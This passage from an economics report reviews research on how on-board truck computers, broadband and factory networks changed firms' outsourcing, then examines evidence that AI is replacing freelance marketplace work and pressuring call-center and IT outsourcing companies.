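A furniture chain that sends goods from its warehouse to its stores can use its own trucks or hire a trucking company (a for-hire carrier). Baker and Hubbard (2003), in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, studied how on-board computers changed this choice between 1987 and 1997. The simpler device, a trip recorder, logged the truck's speed, its unscheduled stops and how long it stood at each delivery. Drivers handed over the data when they returned to base. The more advanced device, a tracking system, logged the same things but also sent the truck's location to the dispatcher in real time and carried messages to the driver.

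Trip recorders made it easier to give drivers a broader job. If a driver only drives, the distance and the return time are enough to judge most of the work. If the driver also unloads and sorts the cargo, those figures are much less useful, because a driver can dawdle at the loading dock and make up the time by speeding. Holmstrom and Milgrom described this problem of paying for a job with several parts. A recorder shows how the driver divided the day, so a company can ask its drivers for more help with the cargo.

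Shippers have more reason to use their own trucks when drivers help more with the cargo, because that work makes return loads harder to arrange. Few shippers can fill a truck in both directions, so someone has to find cargo for the trip home. A hired carrier is good at this, since it knows many shippers and profits directly when its truck is full. But to arrange a return load, it has to know when the truck will be free. Fleet managers told Baker and Hubbard that they could predict the length of a simple delivery to within half an hour, but that a delivery with a lot of unloading and sorting could vary by two to three hours.

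Hiring a carrier also has a drawback, which arises because the carrier owns the truck. No contract can list every circumstance in which the truck should wait at the dock, so the carrier decides. It can therefore strengthen its bargaining position by lining up other customers for the truck, but that effort produces nothing useful if the original haul goes ahead.

Baker and Hubbard's model reduces this to a short comparison. Let g be the payoff to searching for return loads, s the amount of service the driver provides, u the damage that each unit of service does to the search, and h the payoff to searching for rival customers. A carrier that owns the truck puts effort g − us into finding return loads. A broker who does the search for a shipper's own fleet keeps only half the gain and puts in half the effort. After subtracting the cost of the effort, the carrier creates ⅛(g − us)² more value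 from return loads than the broker does, but spends ⅛h² on courting rivals. For a given amount of service, hiring is therefore better when

g − us > h.

Suppose g is 10, u is 1, h is 6 and the driver provides 2 units of service. The left side is 8, so the shipper should hire a carrier. If a trip recorder makes 5 units of service worthwhile, the left side falls to 5 and the shipper should use its own truck. If a tracking system then raises g to 12 by showing dispatchers where every truck is, the left side rises to 7 and the shipper should hire a carrier again.

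To test this, Baker and Hubbard used Census Bureau surveys of tens of thousands of tractor-trailers from 1987, 1992 and 1997. They grouped the trucks by home state, cargo, trailer type and length of haul, and measured how the share of trucks in shippers' own fleets changed within each group. Almost no trucks had the computers in 1987. By 1992, 19% did, and nearly half of those computers were trip recorders. By 1997 the figure was 34%, and tracking systems accounted for all of the net growth.

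| Share of trucks in shippers' own fleets | Groups that adopted few computers | Groups that adopted mostly trip recorders | Groups that adopted mostly tracking systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 to 1992 | 54% → 54% | 50% → 54% | 33% → 32% |
| 1992 to 1997 | 57% → 55% | 50% → 54% | 42% → 39% |

After adjusting for other differences between groups of trucks, Baker and Hubbard estimated that the own-fleet share rose by about 2 percentage points more in a group where 20% more of the trucks got trip recorders. Replacing the recorders with tracking systems on 20% of trucks raised the hired share by about 3 points. Tracking systems also record driving, which favors own fleets and partly offsets the shift to hired carriers. Compared with having no computer, tracking systems on 20% of trucks therefore raised the hired share by only a little over 1 point.

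The results by type of cargo are the best evidence for the proposed mechanism. Baker and Hubbard found almost no effect from trip recorders for raw materials and bulky goods, which drivers rarely help to unload. For food and mixed cargo, which drivers often carry into shops by hand, recorders on 20% of trucks moved about 3 percentage points of the work to companies' own fleets. If recorders had simply been popular with companies that were expanding their fleets anyway, there would be no obvious reason for the effect to depend on who unloads the truck.

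The overall size of the effect is much less certain. Because companies chose whether to buy the computers, Baker and Hubbard also used outside influences on adoption, such as how many of a truck's miles were driven outside its home state, since the computers simplified fuel-tax records for those miles. These estimates agree on the direction of the effect but cannot cleanly separate the two devices. The share of all trucks that belonged to shippers' own fleets fell from 54.6% to 51.7% between 1992 and 1997. By the simpler estimates, the computers account for about 1 percentage point of that drop. The method based on outside influences implies that the share would have risen to almost 60% without the computers, but Baker and Hubbard put little weight on that figure. They were more confident that the computers, taken together, led shippers to outsource more during the 1990s.

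In trucking, better communication helped smaller, more specialized companies. This was surprising because the historian Alfred Chandler had argued that the telegraph made large, integrated companies possible by letting managers coordinate work at a distance. Baker and Hubbard explain the difference using an idea from Friedrich Hayek, who thought that the great strength of markets was their use of information scattered among many people. Technology should help markets more than firms when it makes such information easier to use, and firms more when it makes workers easier to observe. They left open whether this holds outside trucking.

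### Drivers who owned their trucks

Trucking companies can employ drivers or contract with drivers who own their trucks. Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, found that on-board computers led companies to contract with fewer of these owner-drivers. The share of tractor-trailers driven by their owners fell from 14.6% in 1987 to 10.1% in 1992, and on hauls of more than 200 miles it fell from 21.1% to 13.9%.

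Drivers who own their trucks have good reason to look after them. An employee may prefer to drive fast and take longer breaks, even though driving fast wears out the company's engine. But a driver who owns the truck can refuse a return load, and dispatchers complained that this made planning difficult. Trip recorders, which cost about $500 each in 1992, let companies see how their employees drove. This removed much of the advantage of using owner-drivers but did not reduce the haggling with them over return loads.

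Baker and Hubbard attribute between a quarter and a half of the fall in driver ownership to onboard computers. The effect was stronger for trailers that often carry return loads than for those that usually come back empty, such as log or livestock trailers, which fits the idea that haggling was the main drawback of owner-drivers. Fuel records also suggest that employees drove better when the company could check. On long hauls, trucks driven by employees got 0.29 more miles per gallon with recorders than without any computer. For trucks driven by their owners, the difference was only 0.13, although that estimate is imprecise.

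The ownership estimates are more fragile than those for hired carriers. Some of the main results use only the 426 groups of trucks, out of 3,676, that had both kinds of driver in both years. When Baker and Hubbard measured the change in percentage points across all the groups, the effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They point out that nearly half the groups had no owner-drivers in either year, so the share of owner-drivers could not fall there.

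Of the earlier technologies, this is the closest parallel to a firm replacing contracted labor with its own. The companies had relied on drivers' ownership of their trucks to make them careful. Once the companies could observe the driving directly, they had less need for contractors, although people still did the driving. Baker and Hubbard speculate that something similar was happening in medicine, where closer monitoring by insurers seemed to be turning independent doctors into employees.

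### Broadband and outsourcing in France

Broadband was closer to a tracking system than to a trip recorder, because it mainly made it easier to deal with people elsewhere. *Technological Change and Domestic Outsourcing* (Bergeaud, Mazet-Sonilhac and colleagues, 2021) studies broadband's spread across France between 1999 and 2007. Engineers had to upgrade each local telephone exchange before nearby homes and businesses could get broadband, so neighboring towns often got it years apart.

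The researchers used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in outsourcing in cities that had just got broadband with the change in cities that were still waiting for it. The cities compared had similar density and were in the same *département*, an administrative district. France Télécom, the national operator, gave priority to reaching as many people as possible and paid little attention to local business prospects. Before broadband arrived, outsourcing had followed similar trends in the cities that got it early and late, which makes the comparison more credible.

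Five years after a city got broadband, its firms' spending on outsourcing, relative to their own wage bills, was about 9% higher than it would have been without broadband. Among establishments that existed throughout, the rise was only about 3% and not statistically significant. Much of the change therefore seems to have come from new firms that outsourced more than the firms they replaced. The spending data cover only firms with yearly sales above €700,000, so the findings may not apply to small businesses.

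Firms also employed a narrower range of occupations. Bergeaud and colleagues measured this with an index that adds up the squared share of each occupation in an establishment's wage bill. An establishment scores 0.25 if it divides its pay equally among four occupations, and 0.5 if it divides it equally between two. The average score was about 0.38, and broadband raised scores within existing establishments by about 0.007. The increase is small, but unlike the rise in those establishments' outsourcing spending, it is statistically clear.

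The workers who left these firms' payrolls were either cleaners, guards, drivers and warehouse workers, or IT specialists and consultants. Broadband increased the share of the first group who worked for specialist suppliers by 2 percentage points, from a base of 18%, and the share of the second group by 1 point, from a base of 6.5%. Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, says in a summary of the study that broadband also led to new outsourcing companies.

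However, broadband accounted for only a small part of the growth in French outsourcing. Weighted by employment, the share of cleaners, guards, drivers and warehouse workers who worked in specialist firms rose from 30% in 1997 to 53% in 2007. By the researchers' rough calculation, the 2007 share would have been 6.6% lower without broadband, or about 3.5 of the 23 percentage points. The version published in the *Journal of Labor Economics* (Bergeaud, Malgouyres and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same main conclusions.

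Cheaper communication is only part of Bergeaud and colleagues' explanation. In their model, a firm must raise pay to hire more employees but can buy outside services at the market price. Broadband made firms more productive, and as they grew, outsourcing saved them more. The wage records fit this for low-skill workers, whose hourly pay fell by about 4% just after they moved to an outsourcing company and was still about 2% lower five years later. High-skill workers eventually gained about 4%, so lower wages cannot be why firms stopped employing their own IT specialists. Bergeaud and colleagues suggest that a specialist company can keep these specialists busier by sharing them among clients.

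### Manufacturing and the size of firms

Forman and McElheran (2018), in *Firm Organization in the Digital Age*, found a similar shift toward markets among American manufacturers. They used census records on more than 5,500 plants to measure the share of each plant's output that went to another plant in the same company for further processing. A plant that makes table legs, for instance, can send them to a sister plant for assembly or sell them to another furniture maker. The average share that stayed inside the company fell from 14% in 1992, before the commercial internet, to 12% in 2002.

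The records also distinguish computer networks that a plant used to coordinate with outside companies from networks it used internally. A plant whose external use grew by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between plants, cut the share it kept inside the company by roughly 8%, or about 1 percentage point from a starting point of 14%. Internal networks had no measurable effect. The published article, *Production Chain Organization in the Digital Age* (2025), reports that the effect of external networks varied between plants, and that a plant's use of software to manage its own production helps explain the variation.

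These figures describe sales of goods, not purchases of labor, but they show what ownership records don't, that many companies owned plants at successive stages of production and transferred nothing between them. A company can therefore greatly increase its business with outsiders without selling or closing any plants.

Brynjolfsson, Malone and colleagues (1994) examined whether IT would lead to smaller firms by cutting the cost of using markets more than the cost of managing work internally. They measured this by the average size of firms in each industry, as Forman and McElheran explain. *The different effects of hardware and software on production interdependence in manufacturing*, a later paper, summarizes earlier studies as finding that IT led to smaller firms and was associated with less vertical integration (fewer successive stages of production within a firm) and more diversification.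 Firms may therefore have been doing fewer stages of production in more lines of business.

Average firm size is a poor measure of outsourcing, though. A firm can shrink because it buys more from suppliers or because machines have replaced its staff. In trucking, the same computers made carriers larger by leading them to employ drivers they used to contract with, and made some shippers smaller by leading them to give up their own trucks. An industry average would mix these changes together.

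### How far this carries over to AI agents

In all of these cases, people still did the work, and the technology helped someone watch them or connect them with customers. AI agents can do both, but they can also do the work itself, which weakens each of the two effects that Baker and Hubbard separated.

Trip recorders favored companies' own fleets because they let companies see what drivers, who had their own interests, were doing. With an AI agent, most of the remaining cost is checking the result. The recorders tracked speed and time at each stop, which trucking companies wanted to know, but a log of an agent's every step may not show that it copied a wrong figure from a specification sheet. The trucking result applies better to employees who use AI tools than to agents. If software makes it easier to see how employees divide their time, a firm can give them broader jobs, perhaps including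 work it used to outsource.

Tracking systems gave hired carriers an advantage because these carriers could find return loads for expensive trucks that would otherwise have driven home empty. A firm that rents an AI model mostly pays for what it uses, so it doesn't need a supplier to keep the capacity busy. A driverless truck would have no driver to monitor but would still need a return load, so hired carriers would keep much of their advantage.

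Suppliers can still share the experts who correct agents' mistakes across many clients. If an agent fails on one contract review in ten, a furniture chain with 150 reviews a year has 15 failures, too few to occupy a lawyer, while a law firm with 100 such clients has 1,500. Bergeaud and colleagues proposed the same advantage for French IT specialists, and it should last as long as agents need experts to correct them.

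The wage savings in the French study are less likely to last. A firm with a high pay scale can save money by outsourcing data entry, but outsourcing loses that advantage once an agent can do the work in-house, because an agent's price does not depend on what the firm pays its staff. This does not apply to cleaning and guarding, because software agents cannot do physical work.

Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to cut the cost of finding and managing suppliers. The French and American evidence supports this prediction fairly directly, since firms in both countries bought more from outsiders when communicating with them became cheaper. The manufacturing study also gives Klein and Wieczorek's case for markets some support, since Forman and McElheran found that internal networks did not lead firms to bring work back in-house. However, an in-house agent can do some contracted work itself, such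 as writing product descriptions, while those networks could not make the goods that suppliers provided, such as table legs.

For the same reason, the small effects in these studies don't limit how large the effects of agents might be. On-board computers and broadband changed the cost of arranging or supervising work, while an agent may remove most of the cost of producing it. How long the earlier effects took to appear is probably a better guide than their size. In trucking, the opposing effects of the two devices appeared only on long hauls before 1992 and became widespread in the following five years. In France, new firms seem to have accounted for much of the rise in outsourcing spending. If AI spreads in a similar way, studies that follow existing companies through their first few years with agents will miss part of the change.

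## Company spending records and freelance marketplaces

Most research on AI and freelance work uses data from marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr. These data can show that a client has stopped hiring writers, but not what the client did instead. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses records of what companies paid both freelance marketplaces and AI developers. Stevens works at Ramp, which makes software that businesses use to manage spending and pay bills. The records cover card payments and bank transfers by thousands of Ramp's customers from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025.

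Ramp Economics Lab's *AI's First Substitution*, a newsletter about the paper, explains why freelancers are a good place to look for AI's early effects. A company can stop using a freelancer without paying severance, and it usually hires one for a well-defined task that requires little knowledge of the company, such as a logo or a blog post. Such jobs are the weak bundles that Garicano, Li and Wu expect AI to split up most easily.

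### Following the payments

Stevens counted payments to seven marketplaces, including Upwork, Fiverr and Toptal, and to two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. To enter the sample, a company had to spend at least $2,500 in two consecutive months of 2021 and buy something from a marketplace in both the first and second quarters of 2022. These companies were therefore already using freelancers before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022.

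The marketplaces' share of the companies' spending fell from 0.66% in the last quarter of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. The dollar amounts spent on the marketplaces also began to shrink by the third quarter of 2024 and kept shrinking, so growth in other spending does not fully explain the falling share. More than half of the companies that bought freelance work in the second quarter of 2022 bought none three years later.

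The sample rule exaggerates this decline. A company that hired a freelancer to redesign its website in early 2022 is in the sample and counts as having stopped once the redesign is finished, while a company that first hired a freelancer in 2023 is left out. Some buyers would have stopped within three years without AI, and Stevens has no earlier group of buyers from which to estimate how many. However, if finished projects were the main cause, total marketplace spending should have dropped soon after early 2022, but it didn't start falling until about two years later.

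To connect the fall in freelance spending with the rise in AI spending, Stevens compared companies that had depended on marketplaces to different degrees. By the logic of the threshold rule, companies with large freelance bills had the most to gain from learning to use AI. Stevens sorted the companies into four exposure groups by the share of their spending that went to marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022, then estimated

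s(i,t) = α(i) + γ(t) + δ(t)·E(i) + ε(i,t).

Here s(i,t) is the share of company i's spending that goes to marketplaces in quarter t. The term α(i) is the company's usual level, γ(t) is whatever changed for all companies in that quarter, E(i) is the exposure group, and ε(i,t) is the unexplained remainder. The main estimate is δ(t), the extra change among more exposed companies. The method is difference-in-differences, with the least exposed companies as the comparison group. Stevens ran the same regression for the share of spending that goes to AI developers.

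By 2025, the marketplace share had fallen by 15 percentage points more in the most exposed group than in the least exposed, and the AI share had risen by 0.8 points more. In the next most exposed group, the marketplace share had fallen by 2 points more than in the least exposed.

The paper calls the groups quartiles, which would put a quarter of the companies in each, but it also describes the top group as companies that made at least 75% of their purchases on marketplaces and the next group as companies that spent 50% to 75% of their money there. The results fit quartiles better. If the second group had spent that much on marketplaces, its share would probably have dropped by far more than 2 points, since over half of all the buyers in the sample stopped completely.

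### The three-cent ratio

Stevens divides the extra rise in AI spending by the extra fall in marketplace spending. In the most exposed group, each $1 drop in marketplace spending accompanied a $0.03 rise in AI spending, which the paper describes as a 20- to 25-fold saving. The arithmetic is inexact, since the rounded figures of 0.8 and 15 points give $0.05, and replacing $1 with $0.03 would be a 33-fold saving. In the next group the ratio is $0.30, and that estimate is statistically significant only in the final quarter. Stevens thinks the true figure lies between $0.03 and $0.30.

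The difference between the groups is a reason to doubt the lower figure. A ratio of $0.30 on a 2-point fall implies that the AI share rose by about 0.6 points. In the most exposed group it rose by 0.8 points, only slightly more, although the marketplace share fell more than seven times as far. If AI replaced freelancers at a steady rate, the companies that cut far more freelance work should have needed far more AI. Perhaps a fixed-price subscription covers a lot of extra work at no extra cost, but much of the fall in the most exposed group may also have had nothing to do with AI.

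The most exposed companies' marketplace share would probably have fallen somewhat even without ChatGPT. A company enters the top group because its share was high in one particular quarter, and many companies' shares will have been high only because of a big project, then dropped when it ended. Stevens also reports that the most exposed companies spent significantly more on marketplaces in late 2021 than in the first half of 2022, which suggests that their share was already falling before ChatGPT. The later drop is much larger and more persistent, so the end of big projects probably doesn't explain all of it.

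The method also removes any rise in AI spending that the groups share. Suppose the most exposed companies cut marketplaces from 18% of their spending to 2% and raised AI from zero to 3.4%, while the least exposed cut marketplaces from 1% to zero and raised AI from zero to 2.6%. The groups' changes would then differ by 15 points for marketplaces and 0.8 points for AI, as in the paper, which gives $0.05 of added AI spending for every dollar cut from marketplaces. But the most exposed companies would have added $0.21 for every dollar they cut.

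That larger figure overstates the cost of replacing freelancers, because companies also use AI for other things. Across the whole sample, the AI share rose by more than five times as much as the marketplace share fell. Most of the AI spending therefore cannot have replaced spending on marketplace freelancers, and the record of a payment to OpenAI does not show whether it did.

Stevens excluded Google and Microsoft because their AI products are hard to separate from the rest of their sales, and acknowledges that the data don't show the cost of extra engineers or computing infrastructure. The data also leave out the time of existing staff. At the three-cent ratio, the furniture shop that paid a freelancer $3,000 a month for 200 product descriptions would have an AI bill of $90. If a marketing employee who costs $40 an hour spends 25 hours a month writing prompts and correcting drafts, the total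 cost is $1,090, or $0.36 for each dollar of freelance work. The shop still saves almost two-thirds of what it paid the freelancer.

Even this assumes that the shop still gets 200 descriptions of the same quality. It might instead publish 50, or 400 worse ones. Stevens's example of a company that saves $90,000 by replacing $100,000 of freelance work with $10,000 of AI depends on the same assumption, and payment records don't show whether it is true.

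### Which freelance work lost demand

Job posts show what clients wanted done. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) studied 1.39 million posts on a large global marketplace from July 2021 to July 2023. They grouped the posts by the skills clients asked for and compared writing, engineering and software jobs, which they considered prone to automation, with data entry, video and audio jobs, where they thought people did more of the work by hand. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the automation-prone group fell by 21% more than posts in the comparison group. Posts for graphic design and 3D modeling fell by 17% more than the comparison group after image generators such as Midjourney came out.

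To check whether ChatGPT was responsible, the researchers used Google searches that paired its name with a kind of work, such as "ChatGPT writing". Job posts fell about 8% further for each standard deviation increase in these searches. The comparison group is a weakness because it includes data entry, which AI can also do, and data entry posts fell during the study too. If AI caused some of that fall, the 21% figure is an underestimate.

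In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) used finer categories, sorting more than 3 million posts from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 groups of skills. With GPT-4o labels that they checked by hand, they judged that a language model could replace 12 of the groups, would complement 59, and would not affect 45. Posts in the 12 replaceable groups fell by 7%, or by 25% relative to the unaffected groups. Most of the 25% therefore reflects growth in demand for the unaffected skills rather than a fall in demand for the replaceable ones.

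| Kind of work | Change in posts, relative to the comparison group | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Writing "About Us" pages | −59% | Teutloff and colleagues |
| Writing for real estate | −52% | Teutloff and colleagues |
| Writing, all kinds | −30% | Demirci and colleagues |
| Translation, Western European languages | −23% | Teutloff and colleagues |
| Software, app and web development | −21% | Demirci and colleagues |
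| Graphic design | −18% | Demirci and colleagues |
| Engineering | −10% | Demirci and colleagues |
| Machine learning | +24% | Teutloff and colleagues |
| AI-powered chatbots | +179% | Teutloff and colleagues |

Broad categories hide many differences among the jobs within them. Software posts fell by 21% in one study, while the other found rapid growth in two specialties that require programming. The losses among replaceable skills were also concentrated in jobs that clients expected to last three weeks or less. Freelancers rarely have time to learn much about a client in three weeks, so the client loses little specific knowledge by using AI instead.

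Teutloff and colleagues also found fewer posts for novices in the fields that AI complements. This was unexpected, because experiments had shown that AI helps inexperienced workers most. The researchers suggest that AI made companies' own junior employees so productive that the companies no longer needed junior freelancers. That would be a clear case of bringing work in-house by giving employees AI tools, but the explanation is still a guess because the posts contain no information about clients' staff.

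Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) used freelancers' work histories on Upwork, rather than job posts, to compare more and less exposed occupations before and after the new AI tools appeared. Employment and earnings fell in the more exposed occupations. According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), even high-quality freelancers suffered, although *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that the results for this group are not always statistically significant. If good freelancers did lose work, clients weren't just moving from mediocre writers to better ones. Demirci and colleagues object that work histories mix changes in what clients want with changes in which freelancers stay and how hard they look for work. Job posts avoid that problem but are an imperfect measure of hiring, since as few as 25% of the posts in Demirci and colleagues' data led to a hire.

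None of these studies distinguishes a client that does the work itself from a freelancer who does it with AI. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) reports that freelancers have readily adopted AI to deliver client work. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (*Management Science*, 2025) found that the loss of job posts made freelancers compete harder for those that remained, which should keep prices down.

### Upwork and Fiverr in 2026

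The job-post studies end in 2023, when AI systems were much weaker. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) extends the evidence to the first half of 2026 by comparing what people do in ChatGPT with what clients request on Upwork. The researchers all work at OpenAI or Upwork, which would both benefit from a finding that AI and freelancers coexist.

Content writing made up 14.5% of the sampled ChatGPT conversations but only 1.3% of Upwork posts in the first half of 2026. Its share of posts had fallen by almost a third in a year. Video and animation, which people seldom use ChatGPT for, grew to 10% of posts. Chin and colleagues checked this pattern across 63 kinds of work, comparing each one's share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 with its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. In 43 of them, the share of Upwork posts fell where ChatGPT use was relatively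 high or rose where it was relatively low, as would be expected if AI were replacing freelancers. Random fluctuations in the 2023 posts would tend to hide this pattern, because a kind of work with unusually many posts that year would score low on relative ChatGPT use and then lose share as posts returned to normal.

The other 20 kinds of work don't fit this explanation. Six gained share despite heavy ChatGPT use, and 14 lost share despite light use. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, web development's share fell by 2 percentage points while mobile development's rose by 2.3. AI's abilities can't easily explain that difference, since AI writes both kinds of code. The ChatGPT sample also includes personal conversations, and someone who asks for help with a wedding speech probably wouldn't have hired a writer on Upwork.

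In the work that remains, clients are buying larger projects rather than paying much more per hour. Posts that involve AI, such as those asking for AI skills or for someone to improve AI output, have fixed budgets about 52% higher than other posts in the same category and month. Hourly rates are only 1.5% higher, but freelancers on these contracts work about 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

The marketplaces' latest results show the same shift amid a steep overall decline. Clients bought $914 million of services on Upwork in the third quarter (Upwork, 2026), down from $1.02 billion a year earlier (Quartr, *Upwork (UPWK) Q3 2025 earnings summary*, 2026). Fiverr's marketplace revenue fell by a quarter (Edgeman, *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, 2026). The earlier figures for spending per client and for Fiverr's marketplace come from the companies' releases (Upwork, 2025;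 Fiverr, 2025).

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork: services sold | $1.02 billion | $914 million | −10% |
| Upwork: yearly spending per client | $5,036 | $5,418 | +8% |
| Fiverr: marketplace revenue | $73.6 million | $55.4 million | −25% |
| Fiverr: buyers active in the past year | 3.3 million | 2.4 million | −26% |
| Fiverr: yearly spending per buyer | about $330 | $373 | +13% |

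At its 2025 investor day, Upwork forecast that services sold would grow by 4% to 6% in 2026. But its revenue fell by 8% in the third quarter, and management expects a fall of almost 13% in the fourth, according to FinancialContent's *Upwork’s (NASDAQ:UPWK) Q3 2026 sales beat estimates, stock jumps 14.7%* (2026). Sales by freelancers with AI skills grew by 55% to $112 million, from about $72 million a year earlier. All other sales on Upwork therefore fell by 15%, from about $948 million to $802 million.

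Both companies emphasize that average spending per client has risen, but the average can rise without any client spending more. If five buyers spend $100 each and five spend $500, the average is $300. If three of the $100 buyers leave, it rises to $386. Fiverr's figures imply that its buyers' total spending fell by about 16% over the year. Growth in large projects explains part of the higher average. In 2025, Fiverr reported that sales from transactions above $1,000 grew by 22.8%. In the third quarter of 2026, large projects in programming and design were still growing at a mid-teens percentage rate, though more slowly than before.

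### Lost demand or lost visitors

Fiverr's management blames the loss of buyers on a shrinking market for small jobs and changes in online search. People who used to find Fiverr through a search engine increasingly ask an AI assistant instead, and Fiverr's chief executive, Micha Kaufman, calls the result "a funnel problem" rather than a problem with its freelancers. Upwork also reports that AI is disrupting search. If the two companies are right, some of the clients they lost may still be buying freelance work elsewhere.

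Fewer visitors from search can't explain the whole decline. That should reduce posts of every kind, but writing and translation posts fell much further than others within months of ChatGPT's release. It better explains the recent slowdown in large projects, which had been growing until then and which AI is less able to take over. Lost search traffic and replacement by AI can also happen together. A shop owner who asks ChatGPT where to find a writer may accept its offer to draft the text and never visit Fiverr. This will appear in Fiverr's data as a lost visitor, even though the shop has brought the work in-house.

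AI assistants have begun to send some clients back to freelance marketplaces. Upwork and Fiverr now both work inside ChatGPT and Claude, and an AI agent can draft a client's Upwork job post or search for a freelancer. Upwork says that sales begun through this connection more than doubled from September to October 2026, and Fiverr says that sales to first-time buyers who came from AI tools rose about 64% in a quarter. Without the dollar amounts, it's impossible to say how much this matters, but it is an early example of what Shahidi and colleagues predicted would happen, that agents would make outside suppliers easier to find and hire.

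Companies can also keep the freelancer and drop the marketplace. If a shop meets a writer on Upwork and later pays the writer directly, it looks in Stevens's data as if the shop stopped using freelancers. Ramp's records of bank transfers may include such payments, but Stevens counted only the marketplaces. One reader of the Ramp newsletter commented that most companies they knew had hired more contractors in the past two years because of pressure to keep employee numbers low, mostly in continuing relationships rather than for one-off tasks. This is only an anecdote, but the marketplace data cover too little of the contingent work market to rule it out. Upwork's clients spent about $4 billion in the year to September 2025, less than 1% of the $650 billion market size given in Quartr's summary. Large outsourcing contracts and legal work also mostly bypass these marketplaces.

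### How much of the work moved inside

Stevens's records remain the best evidence of companies bringing freelance work in-house, because they show the same companies cutting freelance spending and paying for AI. Together with the uneven fall in job posts, they make it likely that by 2025 some companies had replaced short, well-defined freelance jobs, especially writing, with AI used by their own staff. The evidence isn't enough to estimate how much work moved in-house this way.

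Some of the lost work may have stopped being worth doing. Companies commission many blog posts to attract visitors from search engines, and Kaufman says that such visits are declining across the web. A furniture shop that paid for four articles a month on how to choose a sofa might stop because people no longer click on them. Its freelance spending would fall, and its AI spending might rise at the same time for unrelated reasons, even though no task had moved from freelancers to in-house AI.

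Growth in AI-related freelance work can also be a sign that firms are internalizing work, even though it adds to contracted labor. Upwork says clients come to it for experts who can install AI and fit it into their operations. Suppose the furniture shop pays a freelancer $5,000 to build an agent that takes over the $3,000-a-month writing job. The marketplace gains $5,000 once but loses $36,000 a year, and the $5,000 is part of the shop's fixed cost F. The $112 million in AI-related sales also includes other kinds of work, such as AI-generated video, which clients buy as a finished product.

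The payments also don't show whether the work was done by an in-house agent or an employee with an AI tool. Chin and colleagues describe 2023 to 2025 as an early phase, before the wider use of agents, and Stevens's data end in the third quarter of 2025. Most of the work brought in-house by then probably went to employees, whose limited hours restrict how much more a company can bring in-house this way.

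## Call centers and IT outsourcing companies

Large outsourcing companies have so far held up much better than the freelance marketplaces. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the US Federal Reserve that some kinds of job would be "totally, totally gone", and singled out customer support. By May 2026 he was "delighted to be wrong" about how fast AI would displace jobs. Human Resources Director's *AI was meant to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026) contrasts Altman's 2025 prediction with figures from the Philippines, the world's largest center for outsourced phone support, where outsourcing revenue and employment were still growing in August 2026.

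### Slower growth in the Philippines

The main figures come from the industry's trade body, the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP), and cover call centers, back-office processing and IT services. The last column shows revenue per worker.

| | Revenue | Workers | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $40 billion | 1.9 million | $21,100 |
| 2026, forecast | $42.3 billion | 1.94 million | $21,800 |
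| 2027, forecast | $45 billion | 1.99 million | $22,600 |
| 2028, original plan from 2022 | $59 billion | 2.5 million | $23,600 |
| 2028, revised plan, low end | $43.3 billion | 1.85 million | $23,400 |
| 2028, revised plan, high end | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million | $23,600 |

The forecasts for 2026 and 2027 appeared in *2027年行業收入將達450億美元 IT-BPM行業靠AI實現增效不增人* (2026; roughly, "Industry revenue to reach $45 billion in 2027 as AI raises output without adding staff"), an article in the Manila newspaper 菲律宾商报. IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, said revenue would grow faster than headcount because AI was making the work more valuable. He gave the hypothetical example of work that once took 100 people and now takes 70. In August, IBPAP was still forecasting 1.96 million workers for the end of 2026. By late September, it had cut that forecast by 20,000 and left its revenue forecast unchanged.

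Growing employment doesn't rule out job losses to AI, because companies can cut some jobs while they expand others, and hiring might have been stronger without AI. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan reports that call centers and business-process work added about 60,000 jobs in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. Punongbayan also cites a study in which AI assistance let support workers resolve 15% more issues per hour. If a call center passed all of that saving on, its price per case would fall by 13%, and its clients would have to send 15% more cases to keep the same number of workers busy. Some clients will find more questions worth answering at the lower price, but others, such as retailers handling complaints, have a limited number of cases to send.

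IBPAP attributes its lower targets for 2028 to AI, changes in what buyers want and tougher competition from other countries. The original plan had each worker bringing in $23,600 by 2028, and the revised range implies almost exactly the same. IBPAP therefore expects less business than planned, but about as much labor per dollar of revenue. AI may still have affected the work, because a worker who handles 15% more cases at a 13% lower price brings in the same revenue as before.

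The high end of the new range for 2028 already looks out of reach. The industry would have to increase its workforce by 7.5% and its revenue by 12% in a single year from the levels forecast for 2027. At the low end, it would employ fewer people in 2028 than it did in 2025.

The research firm Cavell expects a similar mixture worldwide, according to Human Resources Director. Cavell forecasts that the number of human contact-center agents will rise from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029, and that automation will prevent another 1.9 million jobs from being created. On those figures, automation would prevent more than half of the growth that would otherwise occur.

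### Results at the large suppliers

Teleperformance, a French company now called TP, runs call centers and back offices for clients in close to 100 countries. TP (2025) reported that its revenue grew 1.5% in the third quarter of 2025, adjusted for exchange rates and acquisitions. On the same basis, revenue fell 2.2% in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.2% in each of the next two quarters. In July 2026 TP expected revenue to grow 0% to 2% for the year, but by November it expected a fall of 1.5% to 2.5%, according to ABC Bourse's *TP (Ex Teleperformance)* (2026).

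The whole decline came from Trust & Safety, TP's content moderation business, whose staff review what people post on clients' platforms. TP's *2026 first half results* (2026) doesn't give the size of this business, but total revenue fell by €83 million on the adjusted basis while everything except moderation grew by 1.7%, or about €75 million. Moderation revenue must therefore have dropped by around €160 million in six months.

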